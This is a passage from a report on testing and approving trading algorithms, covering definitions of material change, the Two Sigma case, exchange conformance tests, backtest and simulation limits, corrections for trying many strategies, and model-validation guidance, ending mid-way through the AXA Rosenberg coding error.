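A narrow definition of material change lets some changes through untested, while a wide one gives approvers more than they can read. Suppose a trading desk has 40 algorithms and makes five changes a week to each, or 200 changes in all. If the firm counts 2 percent of them as material, an approver who spends a 40-hour week on nothing else has ten hours for each one. If it counts every change, the approver has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to read a description but is hardly enough to question the test results. A still wider definition, or a busier desk, would bring back the problem that led firms to stop approving individual orders.

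In 2025 the FCA found that most of the ten firms it reviewed had a clear, documented definition of a material change and a formal process for identifying such changes consistently across the business. Many trained the relevant staff continually on the policy. Some firms had no clearly documented definition, and their staff presumably decided for themselves what counted as material. The FCA did not publish any of the definitions, so readers cannot tell whether two firms with clear definitions would classify the same change the same way.

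Some of the firms had a senior manager approve every change, so they didn't need to classify changes as material or not. The FCA lists this as good practice, and it prevents a change from skipping approval because somebody misclassified it. It may suit a small firm that makes a few changes a week. At a firm like the invented desk, though, the manager would soon be approving changes without reading them, and that could be worse than no approval if it leads colleagues to think that somebody has checked.

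Other firms searched for false negatives, meaning changes that staff had classed as minor but should have classed as material. This is the more promising practice for a busy firm because it measures how well the definition works, but it can still miss errors. Suppose staff class 1,000 changes as minor in a year and are wrong about ten of them. A reviewer who re-examines 100 of the 1,000 at random has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. The reviewer would do better to concentrate on riskier changes, such as those to order size or limits.

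Supervisors are paying more attention to these definitions. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, says in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it expects firms to be consistent about when a material change has occurred. It announced that it would request validation reports from several investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026.

### Two Sigma

All these methods depend on people reporting the changes they make. At Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades on forecasts from computer models, one developer allegedly made changes in secret for 21 months.

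In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Two Sigma, which agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. According to the SEC's order, the firm kept some of its models' parameters in a database that many employees could edit, so a developer could alter a model after its approval without further review. Employees had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023.

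The SEC sued the developer, Jian Wu, that September, and prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu changed at least 14 models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique. A copied forecast contains no new information, but a firm that mistakes it for an independent one may put more money behind it than it otherwise would. The SEC says that Two Sigma traded securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. The firm repaid them, which brought the total with penalties to at least $255 million.

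Wu had a strong incentive to make the models look original, if the allegations are right. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, puts Wu's 2022 pay at $23.5 million. Employees became suspicious in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than expected. Two Sigma began to investigate, and the authorities say that Wu then made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If so, Wu could still edit the parameters during the investigation.

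The firm needed a technical barrier against the alleged changes, such as a system that refuses to run a model whose parameters differ from the approved copy, or at least a nightly comparison of the two. A better definition of material change would not have helped, because the changes altered the models' forecasts, and through them the firm's trades, so they would have been material under almost any definition. A search for changes wrongly classified as immaterial would have missed them too, since it covers only changes that somebody has submitted for classification. A technical check would also catch accidental edits, and nobody would first have to judge whether the difference is material. It works only if the developer cannot also edit the approved copy.

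## What exchange conformance testing checks

Firms run most of their tests alone, but Article 6 of RTS 6 also requires a conformance test, which involves the trading venue. According to *Resilience of Trading Systems*, this test must verify that the "basic elements" of an algorithm or trading system work correctly and meet the venue's requirements. The algorithm must interact as intended with the venue's matching logic, the rules its computer uses to pair buy orders with sell orders. It must also adequately process the data it downloads from the venue, such as prices and reports of completed trades.

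A firm must run the test when it joins a venue as a member, before it deploys an algorithm, and again whenever it or the venue makes a material change. A non-member must also run it when it first connects through sponsored access, which lets it send orders straight to the venue under a member's name. If its orders pass through a member's systems first, an arrangement called direct market access, it tests against those systems instead.

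Venues have a corresponding duty under RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2016* (2016), now numbered 2017/584. They must require members to take the test on a system that the venue provides and keeps separate from live trading. The venue gives the results only to the member.

### A published test script

LSEG's *Guide to Application Certification* (2024) contains the script for the London Stock Exchange. The firm connects its software to the exchange's test system and works through a set of numbered cases. It does some alone and others with a tester from the exchange. These are the main steps:

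| Step | What the firm does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-on | Logs on with a new password, logs out and logs on again | The exchange accepts the new password |
| New order | Enters an order that does not trade at once | The order waits in the order book and the exchange sends a report |
| Amendment | Changes a waiting order | The exchange reports that it has replaced the order |
| Cancellation | Cancels a waiting order | The exchange reports that it has cancelled the order |
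| Rejection | Tries to log on while the exchange has suspended its user ID | The software stops trying and displays the reason |
| Lost messages | Resets its message counter so that a trade report seems to be missing | The software detects the gap, requests the report and receives it again |
| Disconnection | Enters three orders and cuts the connection | The exchange cancels all three, and the firm receives the reports after reconnecting |
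| Mass cancel | Asks the exchange to cancel all the firm's orders | The exchange cancels them, except in shares where trading has stopped |

Some test cases cover the matching logic in more detail. For example, a firm can mark an order so that it never trades immediately with a visible order. In the test, the firm enters a buy order marked this way at a price above the lowest visible selling price, and the exchange should expire it at once. If the firm's software misread the expiry message, it would wrongly show the order as waiting in the market.

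ASX (2026), the test script of Australia's main stock exchange, covers rejected orders more thoroughly. The firm sends one order for a share that does not exist, one of an invalid type and one with an invalid price, and must receive a rejection each time.

The test case for lost messages could prevent the most expensive mistakes. If a trade report goes missing, an algorithm may treat the order as unfilled and buy the same shares again. If the report arrives twice and the algorithm counts both copies, it will buy too few shares, so the exchange marks the second copy as a possible duplicate. But the test's expected result covers only whether the report is resent and what state the connection is in, so the firm has to check for itself that the algorithm counts the trade once.

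Only one order case in LSEG's script is specifically for algorithm-generated orders. The exchange added it in August 2017, a few months before MiFID II took effect. The firm enters an order flagged as algorithmic and passes if the exchange accepts and executes it. A person could enter and flag the order by hand and still pass.

### What a pass certifies

After the test, a tester compares the firm's report with the log files, checking the order of the messages, whether the connection held, and whether there were any errors. The firm then signs the report to confirm that its software conforms to the exchange's technical specifications. LSEG says certification is meant to ensure a "minimum level of functionality" compatible with fair and orderly trading. The certificate covers one version of the software. The firm can skip test cases for functions it does not intend to use.

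Venues rely heavily on what firms tell them about their handling of market data. LSEG asks firms to confirm that their market data software conforms, and its script tests only whether that software can request missed data. Euronext's *Optiq Cash OEG Conformance* (2024), the script for share trading on exchanges including Paris, Amsterdam and Milan, offers no specific certification for market data. RTS 7 requires conformance tests to verify the handling of data that has stopped updating, yet an algorithm that kept trading on a frozen price could still pass LSEG's script.

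The test also examines the software that connects to the exchange more than the algorithm behind it. Euronext's conformance testing policy (Euronext, 2017) exempts components for "order initiation" and "order amendments", as well as any software that sends no messages to the exchange, so many algorithms could trade through one certified application. LSEG requires a new test when a firm changes its software in a way that directly affects the connection, which a new rule for when to buy would not do. Article 6 would still require a test if the new rule were a material update, but rerunning the same script would show almost nothing about the rule.

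### An algorithm that buys too much

Suppose a client wants 10,000 shares, and an algorithm buys them through child orders of 500 shares, one every ten seconds. It should stop after 20 child orders, which takes 200 seconds. But a developer has accidentally deleted the line that compares the number of shares bought with the size of the parent order. If every child order trades in full, after an hour the algorithm has bought:

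360 child orders × 500 shares = 180,000 shares

This is 18 times what the client wanted, but none of the messages contained an error. Each order named a real share, had a valid price and size, and carried the flag for algorithmic orders. The algorithm recorded every trade report accurately. It could also amend and cancel orders, recover lost messages and reconnect after a break, so it would pass every step of the script. No case in the script needs more than a few orders, so the test would end long before the algorithm had filled a parent order.

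A longer script would not help much, because the exchange receives only the child orders, which don't show the size of the parent order. The 21st child order looks just like the 20th. RTS 7 requires venues to monitor members' orders in real time and generate alerts within five seconds, but one ordinary order every ten seconds is unlikely to trigger an alert.

The firm is much better placed to find the fault. A simulation that let one parent order run to completion would expose it in under four minutes, and the firm could stop it in live trading by keeping a running total of the child orders. A fault of this general kind caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

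### The certificate on disorderly trading

RTS 7 deals with trading behaviour separately, in Article 10. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a member must certify to the venue that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading, and explain how it did the testing. The UK version, *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, has the same requirement.

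The venue must provide somewhere to run these tests. It can offer either a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or testing symbols, which are imitation securities for members to trade. In its *Algorithm Test Certification* form, MEFF, the Spanish derivatives exchange, promises members a separate environment with test securities.

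Members must use the venue's system for conformance tests, but they may choose where to test for disorderly trading. The recitals of RTS 7 call a member's declaration "a sufficient guarantee". The venue does not have to check whether the testing was adequate or what the results were.

CME Group's *Algorithmic Trading Annual Certification Form* (2024) shows how little a venue may ask for. Members of EBS UK MTF, a trading venue that CME runs, complete it at least once a year. They list each algorithm's name, owner and short identifying code, and describe in their own words how they tested the algorithms and how they would cancel all their orders in an emergency. If they have described their testing before and nothing has changed, they can write that instead. Someone with suitable authority, such as a compliance officer, signs the form, which has no space for code, trading logic or test results.

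TP ICAP (2023), a broker that operates trading venues, has a similar certificate. The member lists its algorithms by short code and certifies that it tests and monitors them to prevent disorderly trading.

Euronext also requires members to write one document describing their tests, including the scope and the tools, and another explaining how they install upgrades, who checks them and how they would roll one back. Members must supply both on request, at least once a year. These documents could help the exchange spot a firm with no serious testing process, but they describe the firm's general process, not how a particular algorithm trades.

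The venue normally sees an algorithm's orders but not the algorithm itself. After something has gone wrong, the short code lets the venue trace a burst of bad orders to a particular algorithm and call its owner. RTS 7 also requires venues to vet new members, reassess existing ones every year according to risk, and have sanctions that include suspension. The threat of suspension discourages firms from signing a certificate they know to be false, but it does less to stop an honest firm from signing one because it has overlooked a fault.

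The certificate on disorderly trading is only the firm's own statement about its own tests. The approval file may contain both this certificate and a conformance pass. Both can look like outside opinions, so the person who signs off the algorithm inside the firm could easily give them too much weight. If the approver and the venue both rely on the certificate, perhaps nobody except the people who ran the tests has judged how the algorithm behaves.

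### Differences between venues

Most of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review carried out the conformance tests that Article 6 requires. Some of these firms told the FCA that procedures differ significantly between venues. The FCA reported this as a finding without publishing its own comparison, but the venues' scripts support the firms' account.

LSEG and ASX test disconnection differently. Under LSEG's script, the firm cuts the connection and checks that its orders have been removed. ASX's script only requires the firm to send an order with an instruction to cancel it if the connection fails, and the firm passes when the exchange accepts the order. Australia is outside the EU and UK rules, but a global firm may have to meet both standards with the same software.

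Venues also differ on when a firm must repeat the test. Euronext requires a full test for new in-house software and a partial one for new functions. A member that takes certified software to another Euronext market, say from Paris to Milan, tests its messages alone and fills in a web form. That is reasonable for a test of messages, but it cannot replace the full internal review that many firms carry out before using an algorithm in a new market.

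The rules within one venue can also be confusing. Euronext's guide lists a new release of certified in-house software under the full test, but its table of test types lists an upgrade to in-house software under the partial test. A firm has to keep track of a separate set of rules like these for each venue it connects to. The FCA found that some firms had poorly defined conformance testing procedures, which sometimes led to poor records.

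FIA's *Venue Specific Connectivity Requirements Questionnaire* (2025) asks venues in all jurisdictions to set out their connection requirements in a common format, so that the differences are easier to see. Better documentation will not remove all the differences, because venues offer different order types and match orders by different rules.

### How much a venue can judge

Conformance testing matters because errors in messages cause harm. Software that fails to cancel its orders leaves them in the market at old prices, where other traders can take advantage of them. A program that retries a refused log-on hundreds of times a second could slow the exchange's systems for everyone, which is presumably why ASX allows no more than ten attempts, five seconds apart. The exchange is well placed to find such faults because it wrote the message specifications. LSEG can disconnect software that behaves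 incorrectly in live trading until the firm has corrected it and passed the test again.

Exchanges also have a good reason not to judge strategies, because an exchange cannot see whether a firm selling a share heavily there is buying it elsewhere. In the invented example, buying 180,000 shares was a mistake only because the client had asked for 10,000. If exchanges did approve strategies, firms might test less carefully, believing somebody else had checked.

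Both points seem right, and they justify a narrow test. But a venue could test somewhat more without knowing the strategy. It could have the firm connect the actual algorithm, then freeze the price feed or halt the share and check whether the orders stop. Euronext's staff can already halt a share or change price limits on the test platform when a member asks. A compulsory session like this would catch some algorithms that keep trading on bad data. It would catch the algorithm that buys too much only if the firm also told the venue the size of the parent order.

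## What backtests and simulations can show

An exchange can check an algorithm's messages, but the firm has to find out for itself whether the algorithm trades sensibly. The firm can use four kinds of test, which find different faults.

| Test | What the firm runs | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One small piece of code on chosen inputs | Coding mistakes | Wrong ideas about the market |
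| Backtest | A strategy on past market data | Strategies that would have lost money | Effects of the algorithm's own orders |
| Simulated market | An algorithm among artificial traders | Runaway orders, bad reactions to stress | Anything real traders do and artificial ones do not |
| Capacity stress test | The firm's systems under a very heavy load | Slow or overloaded systems | Bad trading decisions |

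A unit test compares the code's output with an answer the developer already knows. If a client wants 10,000 shares and the algorithm has bought 9,800, the code that sizes the next child order should return 200 instead of the usual 500. A computer can rerun thousands of such tests in minutes after every change. A test for a parent order that was already filled would have caught the deleted line in the algorithm that bought 18 times too much. But the same developer often writes the code and its tests, and will put any misunderstanding of the market into both.

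### Capacity stress tests

Article 10 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires two capacity tests in a firm's yearly self-assessment, one with twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and another with twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests cover the firm's controls as well as its trading software, since an alert that should arrive within five seconds is not much use if it arrives ten minutes late.

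ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward. The trading test is harder because it has to cover everything from generating an order to processing the finished trade, so ESMA asks only for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope.

The six-month window can make the test too easy. Suppose a firm handled 50 million messages on its busiest day in January and no more than 20 million on any day since June. A test in December needs to reach only 40 million, twice the peak since June but less than the firm's systems handled in January. Article 10 also doesn't specify whether to measure the peak by the day or by the second, so a firm could double its busiest day's messages, spread them evenly over the session, and not learn how its systems handle a sudden burst.

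### What a backtest leaves out

Past market data record what other traders did when the algorithm was not there. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes replaying such data as by far the most common way to evaluate a strategy. In the simplest version, the software fills each order at the last traded price or at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, although a real buyer trading at once pays the seller's price. In better versions, the algorithm's buy order uses up shares on offer in the recorded market, which pushes the price up for a while. But the other orders still arrive as they did on the day, whatever the algorithm does.

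Studies of shares, futures and currencies give a rough measure of the missing response. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, summarise it as a square-root law, in which 0.5 is a typical value:

price change ≈ 0.5 × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Suppose a share's daily volatility is 2 percent and an algorithm buys 1 percent of the day's volume. By the end of the order, the price has risen by about 0.5 × 2% × 0.1 = 0.1 percent. The algorithm bought some shares before the full rise, so its average price is about two-thirds of that, or 0.067 percent, above the starting price. If the backtest showed a profit of 0.08 percent per order, the market's response to the buying would eliminate more than four-fifths of it.

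Leaving out the market's response to a strategy's own trades affects how large a position looks sensible. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) tested a strategy that trades on a price forecast in a simulated market. As the strategy was allowed to hold more shares, profit kept rising when the simulation left out this response, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain size when the simulation included it. Someone relying on the simulation without the response would have approved the largest position available.

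A backtest can also credit an algorithm with trades it would not have got. Noble and colleagues found that the quickest reactions to a market event reach the exchange about 29 microseconds after it. About a quarter of events followed the previous one too soon to be a reaction to it. Some of these were coincidences, but others probably came from firms racing to act on the same signal, and a backtest can show the algorithm winning every such race.

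### Markets that respond

An artificial market can supply the missing response. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) introduced ABIDES, an open-source simulator that can run tens of thousands of agents, which are programs that each follow their own trading rule. The agents send orders to an artificial exchange in messages modelled on Nasdaq's, and the simulator delays each message to represent computing and network time.

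Each simulated agent draws its random numbers from a separate sequence. A researcher can therefore run the same day twice, once with a large order and once without it, and attribute any difference to the order. Nobody can do this experiment in a real market, because a trading day can't be rerun.

Balch and colleagues used ABIDES to test large orders in a replay of past data and in a simulated market. In the replay, they placed 100 separate buy orders, each for twice the number of shares available at the best selling price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. The simulated market had 100 agents that chose at random whether to buy or sell, plus a trader that bought everything on offer within 1 percent of the best price. There the price settled at a new level, partly because the trade had changed what the agents owned and therefore what they would pay for more shares.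 The orders differed in size, so the two results are not directly comparable. The new price level fitted existing theories of large orders better, but the researchers could not establish which method was more realistic.

Their agents were very simple, so a simulated market made up of them will not reproduce a panic. Newer simulators learn from real order data. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of these on five US shares by inserting an order split into 100 smaller ones and measuring how the price moved. Prices responded to the order in all five simulators, for every share, but did not respond in a replay of past data.

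The simulated responses were too strong, however. Under the square-root law, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. In the simulations of shares in AMD, a chipmaker, it would have moved the price 2.5 to 3.6 times as far. The overall effect in those simulations was four to seventeen times that of a real order of the same size. The price also did not recover convincingly afterwards, whereas in real markets a third to a half of the move is typically reversed. A simulator whose orders looked more like real ones did not necessarily respond more realistically.

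Noble and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting their simulator until an order moved the price, and the price recovered, as a theory predicted. The simulated profits are more believable than those from a plain backtest, but they depend on the theory.

A simulated market is therefore more reliable for finding faults than for estimating profits. The algorithm that buys 18 times too much will do so even if the artificial traders are very crude. Estimating a profit of 0.08 percent per order requires simulating the market's response to within a few hundredths of a percent, and the learned simulators are far less accurate than that. A small live trial involves real traders, but its orders are too small to provoke much response. Simulating one algorithm also doesn't show how several might behave together.

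### Simulation at the ten firms

A firm can properly test whether an algorithm contributes to disorderly trading only in a market that the algorithm can disturb. Most of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review ran their algorithms in test environments they had built themselves, and some put a lot of money and expertise into simulation. The review does not report whether the simulated markets responded to orders.

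At other firms the simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too narrow a range of market scenarios. Some firms tested their algorithms but had no formal written testing policy. An approver there would struggle to tell whether somebody had skipped a test, because nothing listed the tests an algorithm should pass.

Many of the ten firms had strong pre-trade and post-trade controls, but the FCA reminded them that they must still test algorithms properly before release. It found that some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked, and considered conduct risks such as market manipulation more thoroughly in surveillance after the trade. At those firms, an algorithm that misled other traders by placing and cancelling orders might pass every simulation, and the firm would discover the problem only after traders had lost money.

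### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Even a backtest that perfectly models how the market would respond to trades can mislead if the researcher ran many backtests and reported the best. Researchers usually measure success by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They normally state it per year. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but in a one-year backtest luck will typically push the measured figure up or down by about 1.

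Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best result to expect from N independent worthless strategies, each tested on one year of data:

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(0.99), for example, is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99 percent of the time. With 100 strategies the formula gives:

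0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 ≈ 2.53

A researcher who tries 100 worthless strategies should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. With 10 tries, the expected best is 1.57. A researcher can do this honestly. A strategy with two settings and ten possible values for each has 100 versions, and most researchers would call trying them all careful work.

More data reduces the problem slowly, because the expected best Sharpe ratio falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, the best of 100 versions would still average about 1.1. Bailey and colleagues calculate that a researcher with that much data should try no more than 45 independent versions, or the best is almost certain to reach 1 by luck. Even without any search, weak strategies are hard to tell from luck, and according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019),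 confirming a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 with 99.9 percent confidence takes 43 years of data.

A common safeguard is to hold back some data and test only the winning strategy on it. A worthless strategy has about a 16 percent chance of scoring above 1 in one held-back year. But if the researcher rejects each failure and tries another candidate, the held-back year becomes part of the search, and the chance that at least one of ten worthless candidates passes is 82 percent.

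### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed judging a result against the luckiest worthless strategy instead of against zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out the calculation:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and Φ converts the result into a probability. SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected among N worthless strategies, scaled to the spread of results among the trials. The last part adjusts for returns that are lopsided (skewness) or include more extreme days than a normal distribution would (kurtosis).

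Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 over 252 trading days, with normally distributed returns. If the researcher tried nothing else, SR₀ is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 99.9 percent. If the strategy was the best of 100, SR₀ is 2.53 on an annual basis and the deflated Sharpe ratio drops to 68 percent, which few approvers would accept. The strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach 95 percent. The record in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* contained 545 trials and only 139 test days, which put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close to that.

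Correcting a backtest result for the number of trials requires a complete count of them, which an approver who sees only the winning backtest doesn't have. A firm can get this count by having its testing software record every run automatically.

The trials also need to be independent, but they rarely are. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose, test and revise about a hundred strategies in each search. The strategies were so similar that each hundred amounted to six to eight independent ones. For seven independent strategies tested on one year, the expected best is about 1.4. Counting all 100 as independent would therefore mean rejecting some good strategies, although reporting the winner as a single trial would be a much worse error.

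Gençay also built the correction into the search, so that a strategy had to beat a threshold based on all the results so far. Of the 37 searches with the threshold, 36 certified no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. On data held back from the searches, the selected strategies showed no clear evidence of skill in any group.

Under this design, padding the record with mediocre near-copies makes the best strategy easier to certify. The threshold rises with the number of results but falls as their spread narrows, and each near-copy narrows the spread enough to lower the threshold overall. After 50 trials, each one lowers it by about 0.7 percent. To prevent this, Gençay proposes either setting a minimum spread in advance or never letting the threshold fall.

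Statistical corrections don't remove errors in the backtesting software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A strategy can be truly profitable and still do something disastrous once in several years. Suppose the chance of a disaster is p on every trading day, independently of other days. The chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that n clean days leave plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

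(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a year of 252 clean days rules out only failure rates above 3/252, or one disaster in 84 days. To rule out a rate above one disaster in ten years, or 2,520 trading days, a firm needs 3 × 2,520 = 7,560 clean days, which is thirty years. If one disaster happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 years, but in practice the firm would change the algorithm and start counting again.

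The test days must also resemble the days on which the algorithm will trade. Thirty years of data reach back to the 1990s, when people still handled many of the orders that algorithms send today. A computer could simulate 7,560 days quickly, but they count as evidence only if the simulator produces the conditions that cause disasters about as often as the real market does. The basic version of Noble and colleagues' simulator matched ordinary five-minute price changes well but produced too few extreme ones.

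It is sensible to concentrate on stressed days, as some of the ten firms do. If disasters happen only on stressed days, and there are ten of those a year, testing 300 stressed days without a disaster provides as much evidence as testing 7,560 unselected trading days without one. But 300 stressed days take thirty years to occur, so the firm would have to invent most of them, relying on its own idea of what a stressed day looks like.

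Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They found that one shortcut, extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, still required far too much testing. Another shortcut, having several teams write the same program separately, helps only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that different programmers' versions often fail on the same inputs.

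Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. By the same reasoning, a program that has run for one year without failing should be given only about a 9 percent chance of running for ten more without failing.

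### Evidence other than clean days

That forecast is so gloomy because it assumes the observer knows nothing else. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed how to account for the possibility that the program has no faults. Suppose an assessor who has studied the code and how the firm developed it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it has no faults. After one year without a disaster, the chance of ten more is at least about 60 percent, whatever the failure rate would be if the program did have a fault. The chance can't be much lower because a high failure rate would probably have caused a disaster in the first year, and a very low one probably won't cause one in the next ten.

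Testing before release is better at catching coding mistakes than at judging trading decisions. A program that adds up shares correctly will still do so in ten years, but a correctly coded strategy may fail because the market has changed.

Another approach is to put a simple safeguard behind the complicated program. Littlewood and John Rushby analysed such pairs in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the chance that the complicated program fails multiplied by the chance that the safeguard has any flaw. In trading, the safeguard could be a pre-trade control that caps the total an algorithm may buy. Take one clean year, which bounds the algorithm's failure rate at 3/252 a day, and suppose there is one chance in thirty that the control is flawed:

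3/252 × 1/30 = 1/2,520

That is one disaster in ten years, the target that would otherwise have taken thirty years of testing to demonstrate. The one-in-thirty figure has to come from other evidence, such as exhaustive tests or a formal proof of the control's code, which is feasible only because the control is so simple. The limit must also be low enough to stop a mistaken order; Citigroup's controls stopped only part of one. A cap on purchases also doesn't prevent an algorithm from losing money slowly within its limits.

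### Algorithms that learn

Machine learning makes each of these limits more severe. Balch and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns by trading on replayed data may learn to exploit price patterns that would disappear if the market responded to its trades. Training it in a simulated market may only replace one false pattern with another. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that current learned simulators are unsuitable for training algorithms to execute large orders, because they can reward a way of splitting the order that would perform badly in a real market.

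A firm that trains and tests an algorithm in the same simulator will not notice this, since the algorithm has adapted to the simulator's errors. The firm would do better to test the algorithm in a second simulator with a different kind of artificial trader, and to treat a large gap between the two results as a reason not to release it.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from clean days. If a firm retrains a model every night, each version trades for only one day, and a single clean day rules out only a failure rate above 95 percent. The firm can add up clean days across versions only if it has reason to think the versions behave alike, for example from comparing each one with the last tested version.

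## Independent validation and effective challenge

Developers often choose an algorithm's tests, run them and write up the results. Someone else has to judge whether those were the right tests, and needs the authority to block the algorithm's release if they weren't.

US bank supervisors call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the idea in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both documents are for banks and cover far more than trading, but their conditions for a good reviewer apply equally well at a trading firm.

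### What makes a challenge effective

In 2011 the agencies defined effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. The 2026 definition is similar, and each version includes three conditions.

| 2011 | 2026 | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: technical knowledge and modelling skill | Expertise | The reviewer misses the error |
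| Incentives: separation from the developers, and pay and a culture that reward criticism | Independence | The reviewer sees the error but has a reason to keep quiet |
| Influence: authority, stature and the support of senior management | Standing | The reviewer reports the error and nobody fixes it |

The condition on incentives changed most. In 2011 the agencies wrote that independence was a way to give reviewers the right incentives, "not an end in itself", and they suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. A reviewer in a separate department still has a reason to approve a flawed algorithm if they earn a bonus for every algorithm released on time. The 2026 guidance warns of misaligned incentives between developers and reviewers, but no longer mentions pay.

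Reviewers' influence is hard to observe from outside. The Federal Reserve and OCC proposed looking for a record of models that the bank had changed because of a review. This is a useful check, although a short record could mean weak reviewers or good models.

The 2011 guidance explains why a bank should not rely on traders to challenge the models they use, even though they see the results every day. Traders tend to examine the parts of a model that affect their own pay, and they seldom question an error that works in their favour. For example, a trader will complain quickly about an algorithm that buys at bad prices, but may never ask why another one looks so profitable.

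### The parts of validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and suits its intended use. Both versions of the guidance divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. An algorithm that predicts a share's price one minute ahead can illustrate all three.

To judge whether the model's design is conceptually sound, the validator reads the documentation, questions the assumptions and the choice of data, and compares the design with other approaches. The validator also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the forecast responds. If a tiny change in one input turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall, the model is probably unstable.

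This is difficult for a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, because there may be no theory to examine. The 2026 guidance accepts interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, as more practical in some cases. The Bank of England (2026), summarising discussions with firms, reports the view that understanding a model's inner workings is no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails instead. That would put more weight on results, which provide little evidence about failures too rare to have happened yet.

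Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened. One form is back-testing, which has a narrower meaning here than on a trading desk. The validator checks forecasts against actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and need not calculate profit. If the model gives a range that should contain the price 95 percent of the time, about 50 of 1,000 forecasts should miss. If the forecasts were independent, luck alone would seldom produce more than about 64 misses, so 90 would show that the range is too narrow. The validator should also check when the misses occurred, because 50 in the same turbulent hour would suggest that the model fails when prices move fastest.

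Ongoing monitoring after release checks whether the data are still accurate and whether the market has changed. It includes studying overrides, the occasions when people overrule the model. If traders often switch the algorithm off and do better as a result, its developers probably need to rebuild it.

The 2011 guidance also included process verification, under which banks were to make sure that their computer code was correct, that only approved people could alter it, and that a log recorded every change. The database of editable parameters at Two Sigma would have failed this check. The 2026 guidance mentions code only in its discussion of vendor products, even though one of the best-documented failures of model review began with a coding error.

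### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a California money manager, picked shares for its clients with a model that worked largely without human intervention. One part of the model evaluated companies, another estimated risks, and an optimiser balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes what went wrong.

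In April 2007 the firm released a new version of the risk model. Some of its components sent numbers to the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, so the optimiser had to convert the decimals. Two programmers made a mistake in the code, so the conversion did not happen. If the risk from holding too many oil shares was 4 percent, for example, the optimiser would have received 0.04 and treated it as 0.04 percent, a hundred times too small. It therefore gave almost no weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as the risks of a particular industry.

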